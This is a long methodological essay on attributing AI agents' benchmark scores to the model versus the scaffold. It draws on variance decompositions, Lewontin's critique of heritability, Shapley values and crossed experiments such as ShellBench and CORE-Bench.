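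Their main evidence is an experiment that ran every combination of model and scaffold twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the context and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full one also made the agent check its work at every step, and could return to an earlier state when it detected a problem.

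| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The scaffold variance is 18.48 and the model variance is 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the total variation, the model for 3%, and the interaction (including noise) for 9%. Both variances in the ratio include the interaction, which makes up about three-quarters of the model variance.

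The ratio partly reflects which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues chose to test. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built three scaffolds to differ. Leaving out the minimal scaffold lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold would lower it to about 0.2. The thesis excludes such a model, so the lower ratio wouldn't refute it, but the result applies only to closely matched models in deliberately unequal scaffolds. The tasks are also short for a claim about long horizons, since annotators had estimated that a person could finish 91 of the 100 within an hour.

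Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each with two models and two scaffolds. Each reversal depends on a lead of 2.5 points or less. If switching models changes the outcome on a quarter of tasks, as it did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, a lead measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the reversals may not recur on other tasks.

The rest of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower in a general-purpose scaffold than in SWE-agent, so this pair shows no interaction between model and scaffold. These effects are large, but people are more likely to publish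 scaffold changes that made a difference. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the public scaffolds come from teams with different budgets. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where many models appear in several scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally score higher, and they reject an explanation based on the scaffold alone.

The paper's practical proposal doesn't depend on its thesis, because it is useful whichever factor contributes more. Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to cross at least two models with two scaffolds and to report the number of ranking reversals alongside the variances, so that they can attribute a gain to the model, the scaffold or their interaction.

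### ShellBench

In a much larger crossed experiment, the model accounted for nearly all of the variance. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party from contradictory files. It ran 12 models in five scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi) at three reasoning levels, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in Hermes, which left 59 model-scaffold pairings and 53,100 attempts.

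The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and the scaffolds' from 42.9% to 45.2%. For the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, Koc and colleagues report shares of 95.7% for the model, 0.36% for the scaffold and 4.0% for the interaction, which includes noise. They repeated the analysis with only the five best models. The same calculation on their published scores gives the last two rows of this table, and the last column is the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use.

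| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 11 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| Best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 0.4 |
| Best four | 15% | 47% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Best three | 2% | 55% | 43% | 2.2 |

So the experiment refutes the bolder version of the thesis if the fifth model, Muse Wonder Full, counts as comparable to the first four, and supports it if not. Muse Wonder Full averaged 47.4%, 11 points behind the fourth model. Most people would probably not call that comparable, but Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no formal definition of "comparable". They might also object that the tasks are too short, since the median attempt took 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the scaffold.

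Scaffolds affect the scores of the best three models about as much as those of all 11. Predicting each score from the model's average alone gives a typical error of 3.2 points for all 11 models and 3.4 points for the best three. The model's share of the variation in scores falls from 96% for all 11 to 2% for the best three because those three have nearly the same average.

### Equal averages with unequal effects

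Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold had little effect on performance. That is true when scores are averaged across models, but the interaction between model and scaffold explains 11 times as much of the variation in performance as the scaffold alone. The typical model's scores differed by 6.2 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while the scaffold averages differed by at most 2.4 points.

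OpenClaw and Pi have almost identical averages, 45.23% and 45.22%. But Muse Wonder Full scored 7.3 points higher in Pi, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 5.4 points higher in OpenClaw. Claude Code has the lowest average of the five scaffolds. It was the worst scaffold for five of the 12 models and the best for another five, as some of the scores show:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
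| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36.6 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 |

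GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code, an interaction of 11.9 points. The median standard deviation between repeated attempts was 2.0 points. If that applies to these four cells, each an average of three attempts, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.3 points. That would make the interaction too large to be run-to-run noise, even allowing for the 550 two-by-two tables in the grid that someone could have chosen. It is less certain that the reversal would be as large on a new set of tasks, because this set had only 100.

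The three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than they did on average. Each scaffold has its own prompt, tools and runtime, so the experiment can't isolate which of these caused the increase.

The results also depend on the grading. A task counts as passed only if the agent meets every criterion, and many tasks require it to name the files it used. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it did not name the files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about stale information and naming sources, Codex rose from fourth place to first. Several of these researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first under the full criteria, though by only 0.01 points. Even within one experiment, the shares depend on what is measured. For the rate of safety failures, the model's share was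 75.5% and the scaffold's was 4.7%.

### Corral

The 41.4% and 1.5% at the start of this section come from Corral, the evaluation framework that Ríos-García and colleagues built. Its agents work in eight scientific domains. In one, they identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents, and in another, they work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) each ran in two scaffolds, for more than 25,000 runs in total.

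To calculate the shares, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model a set of questions about each domain and used item response theory to estimate its knowledge and its reasoning ability there. They then fitted a regression that predicted the log-odds of success from these abilities and the features of the run.

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
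| Domain and breadth of the task | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
| Length of the tool descriptions | 0.1% |

Other terms in the regression account for the remaining 27%. These shares aren't directly comparable with ShellBench's, which come from scores averaged over the tasks and so contain no variation in task difficulty. Reasoning ability also has a separate value for each model in each domain, so the 41.4% includes differences in which sciences each model is good at, as well as any general superiority of one model.

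The comparison covered a wide range of models but a narrow range of scaffolds. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, and in the ion domain the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard deviations apart in reasoning ability. The two scaffolds resembled tau-bench's react and tool-calling ones, and differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Both had the same tools, because Ríos-García and colleagues define tools as part of the environment. The comparison left out most of the features that Zhang and colleagues varied, such as compressed histories and automatic checks. The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that tool-call format made little difference to these three models, but weak evidence about scaffolds in general.

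Ríos-García and colleagues conclude more broadly that work on scaffolds can't fix the poor scientific reasoning they saw. A separate experiment supports this better than the 1.5% does. They started agents partway through a task by inserting the first steps of an earlier successful run. In domains with a well-defined procedure, one or two inserted steps were enough to raise the success rate. In domains where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, or plan a chemical synthesis, the success rate rose only when the inserted run was almost complete. A scaffold that checked hypotheses throughout the run might still help more than the inserted early steps did.

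### Lewontin's argument about heredity and environment

Geneticists had a similar dispute decades earlier. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Some researchers took a high heritability for IQ to mean that better schooling could do little to change IQ. Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that this doesn't follow.

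Lewontin's first point is that we can't always divide a single outcome among its causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. It would be just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment. GPT-6 Astra's 65.3% in Pi is like the second wall, because neither the model nor the scaffold would have completed any tasks alone.

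Analysis of variance avoids this problem by measuring instead how individuals differ from the average of their population. Lewontin calls the result local because it depends on which genotypes and environments are present, and in what proportions. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely in a new environment, as when doctors treat an inherited metabolic disorder. Likewise, the model's 95.7% share on ShellBench doesn't mean that work on scaffolds is futile. All five scaffolds were finished products, and a sixth could be much better or much worse.

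The scaffold's share of the variation also doesn't measure how much variation would disappear if everyone used the same scaffold, because that depends on which scaffold they used. For the best three models on ShellBench, the scaffold's share is 55%. If all three ran in Hermes, their scores would be within 0.6 points of each other. In Claude Code, their scores would be spread over 9.8 points, with a variance of 17.6, compared with 11.9 for all 15 scores. Lewontin predicted that removing a source of variation could increase the total variation when the factors interact.

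He makes an exception for additive effects. If each scaffold adds the same number of points to every model, a difference measured in one sample applies to any other. But the exception doesn't extend to the shares, which still depend on the sample, as the 94% and 26% in the first table do.

### What a share is good for

The main reply to Lewontin is that a local result can still be causal. Sesardic defended heritability estimates in *Heritability and Causality* (1993), and Oftedal explains and assesses that defence in *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (2005). If changing one thing changes another in a given setting, that is enough to show that the first causes the second there. Egeland agrees in *Heritability and Etiology* (2023), noting that we can know sugar contributes to diabetes without having studied it under every possible condition. Egeland also accepts that nobody can divide a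 single person's trait between genes and environment, so the two sides agree on that point.

This reply works well for crossed experiments on agents, which pair every model with every scaffold. ShellBench's shares describe the effects of changing models and scaffolds within its grid, and they can guide a search there. Someone choosing among all 11 models would gain 18 points over the average by taking the best one, and half a point by taking the scaffold with the best average. Among the best three models, the best one is only 0.6 points above their average, and the best scaffold is 3 points above that average. It therefore makes sense to look for a model first when choosing among all 11, and for a scaffold first when choosing among the best three.

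Sesardic also argues that estimates should carry over to conditions close to the original ones. Oftedal doubts this, because it is hard to tell which environments are close, and a change that looks small can have large effects. GPT-5.1's score on CORE-Bench fell sharply between two versions of the same agent scaffold, Codex CLI, which gives some support to Oftedal's doubt. Zhang and colleagues list the same problem as an open question, because their scaffold variance depends on how the scaffolds are sampled, and there is no agreed measure of how different two scaffolds are.

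For most decisions, it is more useful to know the effect of a particular change than each factor's share of the variation. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) measures a cause by comparing the outcome with the outcome under a stated alternative, with everything else held fixed. In an invented example, fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variation in the height of some plants, and breed accounts for the other 3%. The farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which would add 3 units of height, or the best breed for every plant, which would add 5. The farmer should buy the breed, even though breed accounts for much less of the variation.

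The same comparison for two teams using ShellBench's scores gives opposite advice:

| Current agent | Best change of scaffold | Best change of model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, 53.2% | Hermes, +11.5 points | Claude Fable 5.2, +9.8 points |
| GPT-6 Luna in OpenClaw, 20.3% | Codex, +1.0 point | GPT-6.1 Sol, +42.7 points |

The first team would gain about as much from a new scaffold as from a new model, but Claude Fable 5.2 costs roughly four times as much per attempt as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the team should probably try a new scaffold first. The second team needs a new model. If the teams had relied on the overall share of 95.7%, both would have looked for a new model.

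Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Such a table is impossible to make for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. But researchers can run each model in several scaffolds, and the resulting grid of scores is a norm of reaction. Anyone who publishes variance shares from a crossed experiment already has this grid. Readers can use the grid to calculate the shares for whichever models and scaffolds they are considering, but they can't recover the grid from the shares.

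## Dividing a gain between model and scaffold

Shares of variance describe a whole grid of agents, but people often want to explain why one new agent scores higher than an old one when both the model and the scaffold have changed. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that researchers rarely say directly how much of such a gain came from each. They expect a crossed experiment, which tests both models with both scaffolds, to let each contribution be "read directly from the results". This works when the two effects add up, but when they interact, the gain can be divided in several ways that all fit the same four scores.

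### Why the order matters

Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench v1.1 as well as its successor, Opus 4.6. These are the scores in two scaffolds:

| | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 82.1% | 100% |

Going from Opus 4.5 in OpenCode to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent gains 17.9 points, or 7 of the 39 tasks. Changing either the model or the scaffold alone leaves the score at 82.1%. The second change then adds all 17.9 points, so the scaffold gets all the credit if a team changes the model first, and the model gets it if the team changes the scaffold first.

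These four scores are unusually tidy and serve only as an illustration. Each comes from one run on 39 tasks, and a rerun would probably break the three-way tie. The reasoning settings also differ: Opus 4.5 had reasoning on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 had it off in both. But whenever the model and scaffold interact, the credit each receives depends on which change is counted first.

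Banks have the same problem when they trace a wrong forecast to its causes. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives a simple example. A forecast predicted sales of 16 units at $2 each, or $32, but actual sales were 10 units at $1 each, or $10. Correcting the price first removes $16 of the $22 error, and correcting the volume then removes the other $6. In the opposite order, the volume accounts for $12 and the price for $10. The $6 difference is the extra dollar on each of the six extra units, and it is attributed to whichever mistake the analyst corrects first.

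In ablation studies, researchers work backwards in the same way, removing one part of a finished agent at a time and measuring how far the score falls. Starting from Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, switching back to either the old model or the old scaffold lowers the score by 17.9 points. An ablation would therefore seem to explain 35.8 points, twice the actual gain of 17.9. Adding each improvement separately to the old agent would seem to explain none of the gain.

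### Averaging over both orders

Let M be the gain from changing only the model in the old agent, S the gain from changing only the scaffold, and I the interaction. Then

total gain = M + S + I

and the credit works out as follows.

| Order | Model's credit | Scaffold's credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model changes first | M | S + I |
| Scaffold changes first | M + I | S |
| Average of the two | M + I/2 | S + I/2 |

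The last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which they could join. Two factors can join in two orders, so each gets half of the interaction. In the Opus example, M and S are zero and I is 17.9, so the model and the scaffold get about 9 points each. In the second invented table, where A scored 40% in the old scaffold and B scored 90% in the new one, M is 20, S is 10 and I is 20. The model gets 30 of the 50 points and the scaffold gets 20. These are also the main effects from that table, because the Shapley value and the main effect are the same average when there are two models and two scaffolds.

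Mei and Lin recommend the Shapley value because it is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total gain.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference in every situation get the same credit.
- Dummy player: a factor that adds a fixed amount in every situation gets exactly that amount, or nothing if it never makes a difference.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each factor's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

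With two factors, these properties require splitting the interaction equally. To see why, imagine three small benchmarks whose scores add up to the score on the real one. On the first, only the model matters, and the new model adds M. On the second, only the scaffold matters, and the new scaffold adds S. On the third, the score rises by I if both parts are new and otherwise stays the same. The dummy-player property gives M to the model and S to the scaffold. The two parts are interchangeable on the third benchmark, so symmetry gives them equal credit, and efficiency makes that credit I/2 each. By linearity, we can add the credits from the three benchmarks, which gives the model M + I/2 and the scaffold S + I/2.

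Halving the interaction treats the two factors symmetrically, which is reasonable when the scores give no reason to favour either. It isn't evidence that each factor caused half of the interaction. The interaction could also be shared in proportion to M and S. That would give the model 33 points instead of 30 in the invented example, but in the Opus example it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Wang and colleagues define the "harness share" of variance as the scaffold's own share plus the entire share from the interaction. For the four best models on ShellBench, this rule would give the scaffold 85% of the variance, including noise, and the model 15%. Counting the interaction as part of the model's share instead would raise that share to 53%.

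### A share of 150%

GPT-5.4 in OpenCode solved 33 tasks and Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39, a gain of 6 tasks or 15.4 points. The mixed cells are very different from each other:

| | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 tasks (84.6%) | 20 tasks (51.3%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 32 tasks (82.1%) | 39 tasks (100%) |

Here M is −1, S is −13 and I is 20. Splitting I equally gives the model −1 + 10 = 9 tasks, or 23.1 points, and the scaffold −13 + 10 = −3 tasks, or −7.7 points. These are 150% and −50% of the gain.

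The scaffold's credit is −50%, even though Opus 4.6 would solve 7 fewer tasks in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent. The credit is negative because it also includes the 13 tasks that GPT-5.4 loses in CORE-Agent. Those losses are irrelevant to a team that has already switched to Opus 4.6, and the team could easily misread the −50% as evidence that CORE-Agent makes that model perform worse.

Under the Shapley value, the model's credit minus the scaffold's is M − S, because each gets half of the interaction and the halves cancel. This difference equals the score of Opus 4.6 in OpenCode minus the score of GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, or 32 − 20 = 12 tasks. Which factor gets more credit therefore depends only on these two agents, and neither is the start or end of the gain being divided.

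Percentage shares are unstable when the gain is small. If GPT-5.4 had solved 36 tasks in OpenCode, the model's share would be 250%, and if it had solved 30, the share would be 117%. Both counts are inside the 95% interval for that cell. The scale also matters. In log-odds, with half a success and half a failure added to each count, the scaffold's share is +24% instead of −50%.

One way to limit the instability is to set a minimum gain. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) uses Shapley values to find out which abilities improve when reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, makes a model better at searching for answers. Scores vary by about one point between runs, so the paper gives percentages only for gains of at least four points. This prevents the worst cases, but shares can still be negative. In one agent that gained 20.8 points, reasoning has a share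 of −27%.

### Reporting the interaction as a third term

A researcher can publish M, S and I separately instead of dividing I. Economists do this in the threefold version of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method for explaining wage gaps between groups. Suppose workers in one group have 10 years of experience and earn $3 an hour for each year, while workers in another have 8 years and earn $2 for each. The hourly gap is $30 − $16 = $14. Giving the lower-paid group two more years at $2 each adds $4, raising its rate to $3 for the original 8 years adds $8, and the remaining $2 is the interaction.

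*Beneath the Surface* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to agent revisions, comparing the original agent with versions that contain one or both parts of a revision. In one coding case, the original scored 69.9 for reliability, the two partial revisions scored 69.1 and 68.0, and the complete revision scored 72.6. The separate effects of the two parts are therefore −0.8 and −1.9, and their interaction is +5.4. The Shapley values, +1.9 and +0.8, would not show that each part lowered the score when used alone.

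Dividing the gain into three terms still requires choosing a starting point. Starting from GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the terms are −1 task for the model, −13 for the scaffold and +20 for the interaction. Working back from Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, they are 19 for the model, 7 for the scaffold and −20 for the interaction. Both sets add up to 6, and averaging their model and scaffold terms gives the Shapley values, (−1 + 19)/2 = 9 for the model and (−13 + 7)/2 = −3 for the scaffold. When all three terms are reported, readers can see which starting point was used and calculate any of the other divisions.

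The number of interaction terms grows quickly as factors are added. Chandradevan and colleagues divided an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and giving the final answer. They ran all 16 ways of assigning each role to either the trained or the untrained model, which produces 11 interaction terms. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the roles it involves.

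In one agent based on Llama-3.2-3B, reasoning has a Shapley value of 10.3 points out of a total gain of 31.6, but using the trained model for reasoning alone raised the score by only 0.1 points. Nearly all of reasoning's credit comes from interactions. The largest, 8.8 points, appeared only when the trained model also made the decisions. Chandradevan and colleagues recommend publishing the interaction terms alongside the Shapley values, which seems right.

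### A scaffold with five removable parts

*More Is Not Always Better* describes a larger experiment that tests all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from more than one article. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

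| Component | What it adds | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | An interface for calling tools | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | Instructions to reason step by step | +0.028 |
| Reflection | A prompt to evaluate progress after each step | +0.004 |
| Memory | A record of earlier observations | −0.016 |
| Planning | An instruction to break the task into sub-goals | −0.029 |

Apart from rounding, these values add up to the difference between the scaffold with all five components (0.210) and the one with none (0.047). The paper credits tool use with 70% of the total, but that total counts negative values as positive. Tool use accounts for about 109% of the actual gain. Part of that is an artefact, because the tool component also includes the command for submitting an answer.

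An additive model with one constant effect for each component fits the 32 scores well, with an R² of 0.916. Adding a term for every pair of components raises R² to 0.937 but lowers it from 0.872 to 0.748 on held-out combinations. The paper concludes that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can assess components independently. It also reports that components often help in one combination and hurt in another, which seems to contradict those conclusions.

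Here, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, a high R² coexists with large interactions. Combinations with tools average 0.204 and those without average 0.043, and this gap alone explains about 86% of the variance. The other components have such small effects by comparison that these can change sign without changing R² much. For reflection, the additive model assigns a constant effect of about +0.006, while the measured effect ranges from −0.072 to +0.107. A good fit therefore shows that tools matter far more than the other components, but deciding whether to include reflection still requires checking what else is in the scaffold.

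Some of the sign changes are probably noise, though. The 32-way comparison used a single random seed, meaning one run of the experiment. The paper repeated some combinations with ten seeds, which allows five checks on reflection. It also ran all 32 combinations once with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. This table gives the change in F1 from adding reflection:

| Components already present | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
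| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| Tools, memory | +0.024 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| Tools, planning, structured reasoning | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| All four others | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

With ten seeds, the large positive effect in the fourth row disappears, and none of the five effects at 8B is clearly positive. The evidence is stronger for the sign change between the two models. Compared with tools alone, reflection lowers the 8B model's score by 0.040 (p = 0.008) and raises the 70B model's by 0.072. If one seed is as noisy at 70B as at 8B, the difference is almost three standard errors from zero. But this is one of many reversals the paper could have highlighted, and the 70B model ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so the models differ in more than size.

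This change barely shows in the Shapley values. Reflection's value is +0.004 at 8B and, calculated from the published scores, −0.001 at 70B, although reflection helped the larger model in 12 of 16 combinations. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which components can be added, and some combinations occur in more orders than others. Reflection comes first in a fifth of the orders and last in another fifth. Two-fifths of the average therefore comes from adding reflection to none or all four of the other components, and reflection lowered the 70B model's score in both cases.

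The paper also tests for diminishing returns, or submodularity. In a submodular scaffold, a component would never add more to a large set of components than to a smaller set inside it. The results violate this condition in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 66%. The paper accepts that this rate is no evidence against submodularity, since noise around additive effects would produce violations about half the time. It relies instead on the ratio of the smaller set's gain to the larger set's, which has a median of 0.52, while submodularity requires at least 1. But noise can also pull this ratio below 1 when the true gains are small. Of the 20 largest violations, 18 involve a change of sign, and none is significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

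This matters to developers who add components one at a time and stop when the score no longer rises. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an agent with tools alone gets 22% correct. Adding reflection raises the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result in the experiment. The paper warns that these developers would stop at tools alone, but its own scores contradict this. The method could still fail elsewhere, particularly if two components help only together.

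Newer models may also respond differently. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested individual scaffold components with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on programming tasks. Planning, which hurt the 8B model, helped these models moderately, though by different amounts. Tools and specialised subagents gave the most consistent gains. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tools added 3.5 points and subagents added 4.5.

Each added component doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all soon takes many runs. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a smaller experiment on five extensions of a scaffold called pi, with one open-weight and one commercial model. It would run 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that the effects of single components and of pairs can be estimated separately. This design assumes that interactions among three or more components are small.

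### Earlier Shapley divisions of AI progress

Researchers used Shapley values to divide up AI progress before they applied them to scaffolds. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much of the improvement in image classification came from better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Their statistical model was nonlinear, so they couldn't simply compare its coefficients and used Shapley values instead. In most cases, algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement, depending on which two systems they compared.

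Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60–95% of the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 to scaling up models and training data, and the remaining 5–40% to algorithms.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agents in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, using CapaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains. Their agent had separate components for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each of which could run on a basic or a better language model. They tested all 16 combinations for each of nine models. The Shapley values show where in a fixed scaffold a better model is most useful, but don't compare the model's contribution with the scaffold's, because the experiment varied only the models.

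### Whether the share exists

All these calculations produce a number, but "the share due to the model" may not refer to anything definite. The problem is worst for a single agent's total score, because dividing a total requires a zero point. No agent runs without some scaffold, and an agent with no model would solve nothing. If we therefore score the model alone and the scaffold alone as 0, the whole score is interaction, and the Shapley value gives each of them 50% for every agent.

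To measure what a scaffold contributes, experimenters choose a minimal scaffold and count it as zero. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports an experiment with three tools for translating mathematics into the formal language Lean. Its no-tools baseline is a model that answers in a single attempt, on the grounds that an agent's loop without tools amounts to the same thing. That choice is sensible, but another experimenter could keep the loop, let the model revise its answer, and get a different baseline.

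*Agent That Matters*, a study of credit within teams of agents, reports that excluding an agent through the prompt is a poor substitute for removing it.

Gains don't need a zero point because they start from a real agent, but the answer depends on which one. Here are three routes to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent:

| Starting agent | Gain | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 in OpenCode | 7 tasks | 50% | 50% |
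| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 4 tasks | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 6 tasks | 150% | −50% |

The small number of tasks makes these shares unreliable, but even with larger benchmarks they would depend on the starting point. Ho and colleagues' results show the same dependence over a longer period. Algorithms account for 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, 11% from a 2016 network, and 7% from an early 2018 transformer. Each percentage is a share of the improvement from a particular network, not of GPT-3's overall performance.

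Even a rate of progress can depend on the reference it is measured against. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the computing power used in training, so design and computing power interact. They then consider a series of increasingly large models that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice theirs. They conclude that the rate of algorithmic progress is "not intrinsic".

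The contributions of models and scaffolds are also hard to separate when the two are developed together. Ho and colleagues note a similar problem in historical data, where better algorithms and greater scale have tended to arrive at the same time. For agents, a crossed experiment can fill in the missing combinations, but these may pair a model with a scaffold it wasn't trained to use. The model can then fail just because it writes commands in the wrong format. In that case, M would be a large negative number, I a large positive one, and the Shapley value would mostly reflect the mismatch in formats.

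Models and scaffolds also influence each other during development. Runs recorded in one scaffold become training data for the next model, so the scaffold may be partly responsible for what the model can do. Because a crossed experiment uses finished models, its results attribute all of that ability to the model.

One response is that there is no correct way to divide a gain between model and scaffold. Each one's share depends on the order of the changes, the starting agent and the scale, and no further runs could show which choice is correct. Nadgir and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the effects of models and scaffolds as "not cleanly separable". The view is hard to dispute for the move from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6, where the model's share is −17% in one order and 317% in the other.

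But the same argument is weak when the interaction is small. On ShellBench, going from GPT-6 Luna in OpenClaw to GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex raises the score by 43.3 points. The model accounts for 42.7 of those points if it changes first and 42.3 if it changes second. That is 99% or 98% of the gain, so the model was responsible for almost all of it. The difference between the two shares is always the size of the interaction divided by the gain, so anyone with all four scores can check how much the model's share depends on the order.

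Another response is that the share is a convention, but a useful one. A bank that has to explain its forecasting errors to a regulator needs figures that add up, and a fixed rule stops analysts from choosing the order that makes their own model look best. A company dividing a bonus between its model team and its scaffold team has similar needs. The Shapley value is a good rule for this because it treats both teams alike, as long as they agree on the starting agent in advance. But the result can be misleading if used as a prediction. In the Opus example, the model's share is 50%, but upgrading only the model would have produced none of the gain.

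People who want a prediction can ask the narrower question of what would have happened if only the model had changed. This has a definite answer once they name the scaffold, and they can find it by testing both models in that scaffold. Zhang and colleagues call this a locked-harness protocol and cite the use of mini-SWE-agent to compare models as an example. In one such comparison from the survey by Guo and colleagues, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in SWE-agent with added tools raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%. The effect of changing only the scaffold can be measured in the same way, with the model held fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in the original SWE-agent, so switching to the version with added tools raised its score by 15.4 points.

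The gap between two models in one scaffold may not hold in another. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, switching between SWE-agent and a general-purpose scaffold doesn't affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5, but it changes the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini by about 14 points. An evaluator who tests models in only one scaffold can't tell whether the gap between them depends on the scaffold.

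Asking the narrower question is the best of the three approaches for most purposes, because it matches the decisions people face. A team considering a model upgrade needs to know what the new model would do in its present scaffold. A regulator asking how far agents could improve without new models needs to know what better scaffolds would do for existing ones. Neither the team nor the regulator needs the two effects to add up to a total.

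The question is less clear when the old scaffold would have changed anyway. A developer who had kept the original SWE-agent would probably have adapted it to Opus 4, at least by fixing whatever broke. "Only the model changed" could therefore mean that nobody touched the scaffold, or that its developers made the usual small repairs. An evaluator can run both versions and report how much the repairs changed the score.
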